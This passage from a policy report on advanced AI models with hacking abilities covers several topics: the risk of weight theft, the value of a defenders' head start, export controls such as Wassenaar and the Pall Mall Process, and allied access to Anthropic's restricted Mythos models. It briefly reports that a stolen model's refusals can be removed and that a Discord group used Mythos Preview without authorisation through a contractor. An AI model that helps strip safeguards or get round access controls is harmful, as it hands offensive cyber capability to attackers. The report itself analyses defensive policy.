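Theft would end a head start more completely than any of this. A thief gets the exact model at once, including abilities nobody thought to ask about, and can remove its refusals, as with any open-weight model. The thief might also take a model the developer has not yet released even to partners. Defenders would probably not know about the theft, whereas everyone could see when Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

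There is no public evidence that this has happened, even in the Discord group's intrusion in April.

There are few public assessments of how well the laboratories could resist a serious attempt to steal a model, and they are getting old. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to steal a model and five levels of security. It judged that companies could not yet reach the top level, which would withstand the best-equipped states, and that getting there would take years of work and government help. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that targeted the company specifically. The laboratories may have improved a lot since then, particularly by using their own models to look for weaknesses. Without a recent outside assessment, it would be unwise to plan on a restricted model staying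 out of the hands of the most capable states for the full four to seven months.

### What a head start is worth

Invented numbers can give a rough idea of how much a head start helps defenders. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws when it begins and fix 500 a month. If attackers get an equal model after six months, defenders have fixed 3,000 flaws and 7,000 are still open. After twelve months, 4,000 are open. If the head start lasts about five months, as the record suggests for Mythos-class models, 7,500 are still open when it ends.

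Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Open after 6 months | Open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| Defenders fix 100 a month | 9,400 | 8,800 |
| Defenders fix 1,000 a month | 4,000 | 0 |
| Defenders also find 600 new flaws a month | 10,600 | 11,200 |
| Only half of users install each patch | 8,500 | 7,000 |

The rate of repair matters as much as the length of the head start, because the number of flaws fixed is the product of the two. The pessimistic rate in the table is close to the rate at which open-source maintainers patched the flaws Anthropic reported this autumn. At that pace, an extra six months of restriction would remove only 600 flaws. If defenders find flaws faster than they fix them, the backlog grows however long the restriction lasts, though knowing about a flaw is still better than not knowing.

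The table treats all flaws as equally dangerous, which is probably its least realistic assumption. If the worst 2,000 account for most of the possible damage, and defenders fix those first, four months is enough to prevent most of it. But if Claude's severity ratings are as inflated as maintainers' own ratings suggest, defenders will waste some of that time on flaws that hardly matter. The table also assumes that attackers will find every flaw left unfixed, when they may find only a small share and exploit even fewer.

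A restriction can also lower the rate of repair, because it keeps the model from some people who would have used it to fix flaws. Suppose that under a restriction, defenders fix 500 flaws a month and attackers take six months to catch up. If general release would cut that time to three months but double the repair rate to 1,000 a month, defenders would fix 3,000 flaws before attackers caught up either way, so the restriction would gain them nothing.

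### Useful time or a burden on defenders

People with the same evidence disagree about whether restriction was worthwhile. Its supporters can point to the many flaws that browser and operating system makers fixed before GLM-5.3 came out. AISI adds that, even without these repairs, the lag between closed and open-weight models is useful as a warning, because a closed model's test results show what anyone will be able to download half a year later.

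Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, argued in early autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert expected a leak to speed up attacks without making them different in kind. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but is "nervous about it", and thinks he may have understated the expense and turbulence of adapting by saying "fine".

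Lambert gives good evidence against the predictions of disaster, but weaker evidence that the restriction achieved nothing. Defenders had nearly five months to prepare before GLM-5.3 arrived, time they would not have had if there had been a leak in April. Nobody can tell how much this preparation reduced the harm and how much the danger was smaller than Anthropic said.

The case for open models as defensive tools doesn't depend on settling this. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to Mythos, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools without waiting for a few closed companies to give them access. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, which keeps descriptions of its weaknesses in-house, and no company or government can switch the model off the way Fable was switched off in June. Open models can also cost less. On tasks that both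 models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cisco has released Antares, a group of open-weight models built specifically to look for vulnerabilities.

The best example of an open model in defence comes from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. It used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk, thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its methods in a week. Hugging Face also has some of the best AI engineers, so its success shows little about how hospitals would fare. But hospitals'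 lack of such staff would also limit what they gain from Mythos, so the objection counts against relying on any model, open or closed.

Giving a restriction an end date resolves much of the disagreement. In April, withholding Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits from the public denied attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and the owners of major software used the time well. Now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, withholding the same level of ability hinders a small security firm more than it hinders a criminal group that can rent a few chips. Restriction still deters the many unskilled attackers, but the case for it is much stronger for models that can do what no open model can, such as solving Zero Energy. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks already reflects part of this reasoning by accounting for what attackers can do with other tools.

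## The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software and the Pall Mall Process

Highly capable models now come from more than one country, so a lasting restriction would need several states to adopt it together. Governments have already tried this with hacking tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control products connected with "intrusion software". In 2024 Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process to set standards for the market in commercial spyware and similar tools.

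### How Wassenaar controls work

The Wassenaar Arrangement is named after the suburb of The Hague where states agreed in 1995 to create it. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War body of 17 countries, and now has 42 members, according to its website. They include the United States, Britain, Japan, India, Russia and most of the European Union. China and Israel are not members, although several of the best-known spyware companies are Israeli.

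The Wassenaar members keep one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods and technologies. Experts discuss changes to the lists, which all the members must then approve at a meeting normally held every December. Each government writes the agreed entries into its own law. When a company wants to export a listed item, its own government alone decides whether to grant a licence. Every six months the members tell one another about their arms exports to countries outside the group, and about certain dual-use exports to those countries that they have allowed or refused.

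According to a WTO document, Wassenaar decisions are binding only politically. The arrangement's small secretariat in Vienna cannot punish anyone. If one member refuses to let a company sell spyware to a foreign police force and another member allows a similar sale, nobody can overrule the second member.

The need for consensus has become a bigger obstacle since Russia invaded Ukraine. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the lists and that the EU and a growing number of states responded with their own controls. American and European officials have discussed continuing without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one", according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). Excluding Russia would remove its veto but still leave China outside the regime.

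### The 2013 entry and why researchers objected

The 2013 controls grew out of human rights campaigns. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to the Libyan government, while others pressed Britain to stop repressive governments from getting intrusion software. The British and French governments then negotiated two additions to the dual-use list, one for systems that monitor internet traffic and one for intrusion software. According to SecurityWeek, the additions were meant to make business harder for companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team, which sold spyware to governments.

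The definition of intrusion software, part of which Just Security quoted at the time, has two conditions. First, the software must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. Second, it must either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it runs instructions from outside. Diverting a program in this way is what an ordinary exploit does, and it is roughly what an AI model has to achieve to reach the top level of ExploitBench.

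The Wassenaar members listed the equipment and software for creating, operating or delivering intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Negotiators told Just Security that they wanted to curb trade in the systems that spread and run intrusion software, including large commercial surveillance programs, without restricting the exploits and malware that researchers use.

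The word "technology" caused the trouble because in export law it includes know-how. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's product and emails the company an explanation of how to exploit it. That explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software, so the researcher might need a licence to send it. Penetration testers had a similar problem because their tools create and deliver exploits.

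The drafters defined intrusion software by its techniques, which attackers and security testers share. Spyware is abusive because it is used without the target's consent, which nobody can determine by examining the code. Some researchers proposed instead to control software that secretly extracts data. That would have left much exploit research uncontrolled, though probably not every tool that testers use to show a client what an intruder could steal.

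### The American draft and the exemptions

In May 2015 BIS, the Commerce Department's export control agency, published a draft rule to apply the new controls in the United States. Companies would have needed a licence to export controlled products to any destination except Canada, and BIS would normally have refused licences for products containing zero-day exploits. Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes "a deluge of public comments" from industry and civil society. Many commenters warned that the broad wording would discourage legitimate research around the world and damage American security. BIS dropped the draft, and the US government went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry.

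Katie Moussouris, who later reviewed Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5, took part in those talks. She wrote in The Hill that every member except the United States had already applied the controls. Part of the problem may therefore have been the strictness of the American draft. But the lack of similar protests elsewhere is weak evidence that the wording was harmless, since researchers in other countries may not have known about the rules or may have ignored them.

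In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology "do not apply to 'vulnerability disclosure' or 'cyber incident response'", according to The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017). The Boston researcher can now send the email without a licence, and Anthropic can report flaws to open-source maintainers abroad without one. But the exemption for disclosure covers communication with people responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, so two researchers who compare exploits out of curiosity do not clearly qualify. SecurityWeek reported that the wording was still broad enough to worry the industry.

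BIS finally issued an American rule in October 2021, and it took effect the following March. The rule includes a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies send most of the controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. The exception does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran, and it is much narrower for customers in China and Russia, particularly government ones. A company also loses the exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

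That last condition fixes much of what was wrong with the 2013 controls, because it depends on how a tool is used rather than the technique behind it. Its weakness is that the exporter has to judge what a customer intends, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they vet security workers.

### What happened to the spyware trade

The spyware trade is still large. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (2024) mapped 435 companies, people and other entities across 42 countries. Freedom House, which monitors political rights, has identified 48 governments that pursue exiles and refugees abroad, at least 19 of which use commercial spyware. *Apple notifications alert victims in 99 countries about mercenary spyware infections* (Starks, 2026) reports that Apple warned people in those countries in October 2026 that spyware had targeted them. The same month, The Citizen Lab's *Exposing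 AdFection* described how attackers used targeted advertisements to infect devices at the broadcaster Al Jazeera with spyware from the Israeli company Candiru, without the victims having to click on anything.

None of this measures the effect of the Wassenaar entry, because nobody knows how large the trade would have been without it. The controls may have stopped sales that never became public, but they did not keep spyware from governments that abuse it. Two cases help explain why.

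FinFisher, one of the companies the entry targeted, was based in Munich. In May 2023, prosecutors there charged four of its former managers with selling spyware to Turkey's intelligence service without a licence. They alleged that the group had routed the 2015 deal, worth about €5 million, through a company in Bulgaria and had named a Turkish customs authority as the customer. Prosecutors could bring these charges because of the controls, but they did so eight years after the contract, when the company had already collapsed.

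The Greek government acknowledged in December 2022 that it had licensed Intellexa to export its Predator spyware to Madagascar. Greece belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which leaves licensing decisions to its members, so Intellexa did not have to evade the controls for this sale at least.

Corporate structures make intrusion software vendors harder to supervise. The Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) calls Intellexa "a complex web of holding companies and vendors". This structure lets Intellexa choose which countries to sell from. *Mythical Beasts* (2026), a later Atlantic Council study of brokers and resellers, identifies their secrecy as a gap in current policy. Secretive resellers are also a problem for AI developers.

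### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners to address "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", meaning hacking products and services that companies sell, including spyware. Unlike the Wassenaar members, the participants do not keep a control list. Their commitments cover governments' own purchases and use of these tools as well as exports.

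A second conference, in Paris in April 2025, drew 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). It produced a code of practice for states, which 21 governments supported at the time. The United States joined within weeks. Latvia and Belgium joined later, as the UK government recorded on its website, bringing the total to 27. Israel, China, Russia and India have not signed.

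The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary. The states that support it say they will license exports only to a specific user for a defined lawful purpose, and without hindering legitimate security work. They also plan to keep irresponsible companies out of government contracts, to have independent bodies oversee their own use of hacking tools, and to discourage former government hackers from selling their skills to irresponsible buyers. Many of the commitments are only to "explore opportunities" for action. A consultation before the conference covered an international oversight body for the market, according to the UK government's *Pall Mall Process Consultation Summary Report*, but the code did not create one.

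Signing the code is also weak evidence that a government has used surveillance tools responsibly. Greece supports the code, but Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* names it among the democracies where officials have misused such tools. Some participants complained that Britain and France were trying to limit other countries' access to these tools while promoting their own spyware industries.

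On 11 November 2026, at a third conference, governments adopted guidelines for commercial hacking companies. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk, but there are no penalties for companies that ignore them. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, reports that 43 countries attended but only 14 governments endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. That is about half the number that support the code, and the reasons for the difference are not public. The French foreign ministry responded to doubts about a voluntary text by saying that a government that gives its word in front of its peers has still made a commitment.

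Human rights groups wanted the code to go further. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now, a digital rights group, said campaigners had asked for mandatory "kill switches", which would let a company disable a tool after selling it. In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026), Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, said there is no clear way to track the steps governments are taking at home, which is a more basic weakness. Without such tracking, even the code's supporters cannot tell whether it has changed anything.

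AI has been part of these talks since at least 2025. In the code, governments predicted that AI would make intrusion tools more widely available and harder to monitor and regulate, but would also help defenders. AI was also a main topic at the November conference, and the French ministry listed it as a subject for further work. Neither text sets rules for AI models.

### Where the comparison with AI models fails

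The 2013 entry applies to products "specially designed or modified" for intrusion. A spyware company's control system fits that description. Claude Mythos 5 probably does not, since people also use the same model, as Fable, for programming and office work. The wording fits GPT-5.6-Cyber better, because OpenAI trained it for some kinds of exploit work. As written, the entry could therefore cover a specialised model and miss a general one that is better at hacking.

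States could avoid this problem by listing any model that scores above a set level on a cyber test. But everything the model does would then need a licence, including work unrelated to security. The American order of June 2026 had this defect, which is a larger version of the overreach researchers complained about in 2015.

Export controls also fit hosted AI tools poorly, because BIS has generally treated the use of hosted software as a service, not an export, in its guidance. But a host has more control over its customers than most spyware sellers have over theirs. Anthropic can close an account, so it already has the kill switch that Access Now wants for spyware. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to change little to follow the November guidelines.

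The Wassenaar lists have a gap for open-weight models that rewording the intrusion software entry would not close. The controls generally exempt software and technology in the public domain, meaning anything available without restrictions on sharing it further. A developer may therefore be able to publish its weights without a licence, but could need one to send the same file privately to a single foreign customer. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints. The period before publication is an obvious one, but the most capable open-weight models come from China, which has no obligations under Wassenaar.

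Speed may be the hardest problem. The Wassenaar members took four years to correct the 2013 wording, and the United States took eight to bring its own rule into force. Open-weight models have been catching up with restricted ones in four to seven months. A group that changes its lists once a year, and only when all 42 members agree, could easily add a level of ability to its lists after anyone can download a model that has it.

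The later exceptions to the 2013 entry are a more useful precedent than the entry itself. The 2017 exemptions and the 2021 American exception both depend on who receives a tool and what they will do with it. States that want a common rule for restricted AI models could start by agreeing which foreign defenders should get access and what checks they must pass, and leave the definition of a dangerous model fairly loose.

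### Proposals to list AI models

The Wassenaar members' latest announced changes do not mention AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among other things. The members keep their discussions confidential, so a member may have proposed an entry on AI models without outsiders knowing. Their next meeting is due in Vienna this month.

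On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use a model through an API. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Companies would have to register certain exports in advance while the ministries finish the list.

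The draft would face the same problem as the 2013 controls, because defenders need to discover vulnerabilities as much as attackers do. The exception for APIs would let foreign customers use a hosted Chinese model for attack or defence, subject to whatever checks its developer makes. The effect on open-weight models would depend largely on whether Chinese officials treated publishing the weights as an export.

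## The dispute over allied access to Mythos

Claude Mythos runs only on computers belonging to Anthropic and its American cloud partners, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it could make Anthropic cut off every foreign user. An allied government that wants its own hospitals, banks or security agencies to use the model therefore needs the cooperation of both Anthropic and the US government. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received Mythos 5 in September, and foreign organisations can now apply for the newest version, but they have no public guarantee that they will keep their access.

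### A mostly American first group

All eleven partners that Anthropic named at the launch of Project Glasswing in April have their headquarters in the United States. This is partly because Anthropic favored widely used code, much of which American companies write. A hospital in Lyon benefits when Microsoft fixes Windows, but it gets no help with software that only French hospitals use.

European institutions, banks and Japan were among those asking for access. JPMorganChase had Mythos Preview from the first day, but no European bank had a Mythos model in mid-June, according to *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). Banks had particular reason to worry because security experts believed the model could make attacks on their systems much more powerful.

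In late April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120 organisations. The White House objected, citing security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) notes that the two sides had only recently begun to repair relations after their dispute over military use of Claude. Bloomberg had also just revealed that a group on Discord had been using Mythos Preview without permission, which probably weakened the case for adding users.

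David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials raised the objection about computing power. They believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors and that its new deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom would take time to provide more, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. The government had its own stake because the NSA was one of roughly 50 organisations already using the model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that the company was still talking to the government about adding organisations, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

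The news reports do not identify the 70 companies as foreign, so the White House was not necessarily objecting to foreign access. But Americans had taken most of the first places, so any freeze hurt foreign applicants most. The freeze was brief, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, more than twice the number the White House had opposed.

### Three months' wait for ENISA

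The Financial Times reported in June that ENISA was among the organisations with access, but ENISA seems to have had only an offer. Two weeks after the expansion, Rose and colleagues wrote that the EU was still seeking Mythos to study the model's implications. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised Mythos 5 three months before ENISA got it.

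The June export controls lasted 18 days, so they account for only about a fifth of the delay. Some of the rest may have come from Anthropic's continuing coordination with the US government over foreign partners and from its negotiations with the European Commission, the EU's executive.

On 10 September the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated "Critical" for cyber risk, so it could compare the two companies' products.

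By then Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model. The company had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA could not use it. ENISA also lost most of its head start because of the delay. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the three months from the model's release to selected partners in June. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, about as capable as Mythos 5, came out in November. The June partners therefore had roughly five months, minus the shutdown, before anyone could download a comparable model, while ENISA had about two.

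### "Trusted partners" at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, three days after the American order. Allies were used to American controls on chips. Controls on the models themselves, which applied even to citizens of close allies, were new and harsher, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Newsday (2026) reported that the dispute also increased European distrust of American dominance in AI.

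At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed an exemption with Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary who had signed the order. It would let a limited number of "trusted partners" outside the United States use the most advanced American models. Diplomatic sources cited by Rose and colleagues said these partners could be countries or companies.

Allies would gain some control over access if the trusted partners were countries, but little if they were companies. If France were a trusted partner, the French government could presumably decide which French hospitals and banks qualified. If the partners were companies, American officials could approve or refuse each one, as they had just done when they approved 111 organisations for Mythos.

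France's president, Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the summit, expected progress on access within weeks. He accepted that the Americans had a security concern but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" in some respects, according to Arab News' *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (2026). The White House committed to very little in public. One official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

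The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the leaders on the last day to discuss access and threats to national security. According to the G7 Research Group, this was the first time that AI company founders and chief executives had attended such a session. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the proposal had no binding result. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

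The summit did not produce an agreement on access. In Macron (2026), *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, the president listed nine statements the leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, and none was devoted to advanced AI. In their statement on economic growth, however, the G7 (2026) leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to work with financial supervisors and the industry on the rapid advance of AI models. Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, describes the task as assessing the effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs.

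Macron also announced a "platform" for democracies to set common standards and share what they learned about cyber threats and how to deal with them. Ministers were to complete this work in September. By then, the controls were gone and nobody needed an exemption from them, so the allies had much less reason to hurry.

### What had come of the talks by December

Since then the G7 has moved further on sharing information than on sharing models. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, talked with his G7 counterparts about setting up an international AI safety organisation, according to *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026).

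The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October. France, which chaired the meeting, published a statement calling for a coordinated approach to understanding and sharing information about the risks and incidents that advanced models cause. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the ministers discussed what developers could do at every stage, including before release, but wanted cooperation with them to be voluntary. They also considered a high-level group that would coordinate the G7's existing work if a serious AI development happened quickly.

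There is a good case for such a group because four G7 bodies now deal with parts of the problem: one for digital policy, one made up of national cybersecurity agencies, one for finance ministries and central banks, and one for foreign ministries. If a new model could break into payment systems, all four would have a claim to deal with it. But the ministers listed the group as an option without deciding to create it.

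*Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November and published by the Prime Minister of Canada, reaffirms the signatories' shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Those aims can conflict, as they did when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it thought wide availability would make the model unsafe.

Meanwhile, Anthropic changed its own rules in October in a way that probably did more for foreign defenders than the diplomacy. In early December, access works like this:

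| User outside the United States | What it can get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in a country Anthropic serves | Claude Fable 5.2, with its cyber safeguards | Anthropic |
| A bank or hospital defending its own systems | Mythos 5.2, by applying for Defense Access | Anthropic |
| A company that carries out authorised attacks | Mythos 5.2 with fewer blocks, by applying for Red Team Access | Anthropic |
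| A company that tests power grids or transfers between banks | The least restricted version, by applying for Specialized Access | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, since September | Anthropic, after talks with the Commission |

The Commerce Department could still override any of these decisions by reimposing the June controls. A European bank that passes every check could therefore lose access to Mythos because of a disagreement between Anthropic and the US government.

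### Fear of diversion and scarce computing power

The strongest American argument for keeping the access list short is that a foreign partner might use the model to help a hostile state. The disputed suspicions about a South Korean partner in June involved this risk. Without stealing the model's weights, an employee could run a rival government's requests through an approved account or hand over an unpatched flaw that the model had found.

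However, nationality is a poor measure of this risk. The Discord group got in with the help of one of Anthropic's contractors, not through a foreign government. A French bank with well-guarded accounts may be a safer user than a careless American supplier. An ally's laws still matter because its government might force a company to share its access, and Anthropic already considers this when it vets organisations. But that is a reason to assess countries individually, whereas the June order treated Canada and China alike.

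Adding 70 organisations could also have strained Anthropic's computing capacity and slowed the service for everyone, because a model searching a large body of code can work for hours and produce a great deal of text. But within six weeks of the White House's objection, Anthropic had added 150 organisations and opened Fable 5 to the general public, which suggests that the shortage was not severe. Anthropic may have gained capacity in the meantime, so the officials could have been right about the shortage in April. Even if they were, Anthropic could have limited each partner's use or given priority to urgent work without excluding anyone.

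### Access as leverage

European leaders worry more about losing access later than about being refused it at the start. ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus* quotes the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, as saying that France could not rely on the "goodwill of certain partners" able to cut off the Anthropic model. A hospital that builds its security around a model becomes more vulnerable if it loses access. The United States could use this dependence to press an ally on trade or defence.

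There is no public evidence that it has done so. The June order also cut off Americans, and officials justified it by the danger of the models, not by anything an ally had done. But the order showed that the government can cut off access within hours, and allies can take that power into account even if the government never threatens to use it.

Macron replied that wider access was in Washington's own interest, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, Stargardter reports. His argument has become stronger since June, because a foreign company that fears another shutdown can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which nobody can switch off. American leverage therefore depends on models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, that are clearly better than anything foreigners can download.

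### Regulators without the model

Public authorities also have reason to want access because they have to supervise the risks that these models create. Before September, ENISA could use Fable 5, but the model's classifiers block the hacking abilities that a cybersecurity agency most needs to measure.

European law offers a partial remedy. BDM places ENISA's tests under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. That article mainly sets duties for developers, such as testing their models and reporting serious incidents. Article 92 is more useful here because it lets the Commission request access to such a model and evaluate it itself, but it does not entitle European companies to use the model. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for ENISA's access, which sounds more like a negotiated favour than the use of a legal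 power.

Central banks also need to know whether the banks they supervise could withstand an attacker with a model like Mythos, and the G7 leaders have now asked them to consider such models. The AI Security Institute's public results come from simulated company networks, so they are weak evidence of how the model would perform against a system that settles payments between banks. A central bank could learn much more by having specialists run the model against a copy of its own payment system.

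Mythos does not have to go to every bank at once. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, has warned about immediate broad access. Caution makes particular sense for banks. If a model reports a thousand possible flaws in a week, the bank has to check and fix them without interrupting its customers' payments. Until it finishes, it holds a list that would be useful to thieves.

### One unpatched country

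Defenders in different countries often depend on the same systems. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, made this argument to the G7 leaders, saying that "our financial systems are interconnected". Suppose banks in ten countries exchange payments through one network, and a flaw in their software lets an intruder send false instructions. If American restrictions help to leave the flaw unfixed in just one country, an attacker can enter through that country's banks and send false payments to banks in the other nine, including American ones.

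Patching a flaw in one country can increase the danger elsewhere for a while, because attackers can learn about the flaw from the fix. Telling foreign operators in advance would help them prepare.

But giving the tenth country Mythos would help only if its banks did not know about the flaw. If a patch exists and they have not installed it, they need staff and time to do so. Interconnection is therefore a better argument for widely sharing warnings than for widely sharing the model. Direct access matters most for the organisations that run the shared network, and for software that nobody in the United States has reason to examine.

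### Buying American or building in Europe

The Commission wants to use the best American models while Europe develops its own. At Evian, von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said European access was in both sides' interest. In July, the Commission set out a cybersecurity plan for AI, as Euronews reported in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

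Others put more weight on independence. Lecornu made his remark about goodwill while promoting French control over AI. Rose (2026), in *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, reports that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Europe needed to catch up on technology. The Commission has planned large computing centres and proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies, but critics quoted by Stargardter say Europe is years behind.

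If Europe had its own model, no foreign company or government could switch it off. But this would do little for defenders now, because head starts have lasted months and building a leading AI industry takes years. European organisations could instead run a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines without anyone's permission. They would have to check the model carefully before trusting it with descriptions of their weaknesses, and they would still lack the abilities of the newest American models. Using both Anthropic and OpenAI, as ENISA does, protects against a dispute with one company but not against the US government, which can restrict both.

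### Four ways to share

One remedy is for allied governments to agree on a common standard for vetting defenders and to accept each other's approvals. A Danish energy company could then qualify once instead of persuading Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government separately. Anthropic's requirements for its three tiers could be a starting point for the standard. However, one careless government could let an unsuitable user into every programme, so members would need a way to challenge each other's approvals. Wassenaar has a similar weakness, as Greece's spyware licence for Madagascar showed.

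Access through national AI security institutes would be easier to control, because a small team in a government building has few accounts to steal. Britain's institute already tests the leading models. Britain and Canada renewed their cooperation on 13 October, and their institutes will share information about risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). This approach largely solves the problem of regulators being unable to examine the models. It does much less to get vulnerable software repaired, because an institute does not own a hospital's software, for example, and has no authority to change it. Countries without a capable institute would have to rely on another country's.

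Governments could also share findings instead of models. An approved team would run Mythos on software that several countries use and send each owner a description of any flaw it finds, with a patch where possible. Macron's platform includes a version of this idea. Sharing findings avoids most of the concern that the model will be diverted, needs less computing power than having ten countries search the same code, and helps defenders who could not use the model well themselves. But many governments also have agencies that break into computers. If ten governments learn of a flaw before anyone can fix it, any of them might exploit it. It would be safer to tell the software's maintainer first and give governments only what they need to protect their systems until the patch is ready.

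Shared findings work less well for software that a state keeps private. Estonia would have to send a government system's code to an American company's service or let a foreign team inspect it. An open-weight model on the government's own machines may be the better choice for such code, even if it finds fewer flaws.

The most ambitious proposal is an independent body. Anthropic has suggested that one with public and private members might eventually take over work like Glasswing's. Von der Leyen wants independent organisations to evaluate models before they go on sale, and Solomon's proposed safety organisation could do something similar. An evaluator measures what a model can do, while a body that chose the users would need to investigate companies, hear appeals and sometimes refuse a powerful government. States are likely to accept an evaluator sooner because it would take less power from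 them.

Neither body could overrule an American export order without a change in US law. The United States could reassure its allies more quickly by publishing an exception for vetted defenders in named countries, as it did for hacking tools in 2021. It could still withdraw the exception in an emergency, but a hospital in Lyon would know in advance what it had to do to keep its access and what would justify taking it away.

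## The US–China talks on AI and cyberattacks

American companies make the strongest restricted models, and Chinese companies publish the strongest models that anyone can download. A limit on who can use AI for hacking is therefore unlikely to last unless both countries keep to it. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks and to warn each other about serious AI incidents, but they had not agreed to restrict any model.

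### From Geneva to Shenzhen

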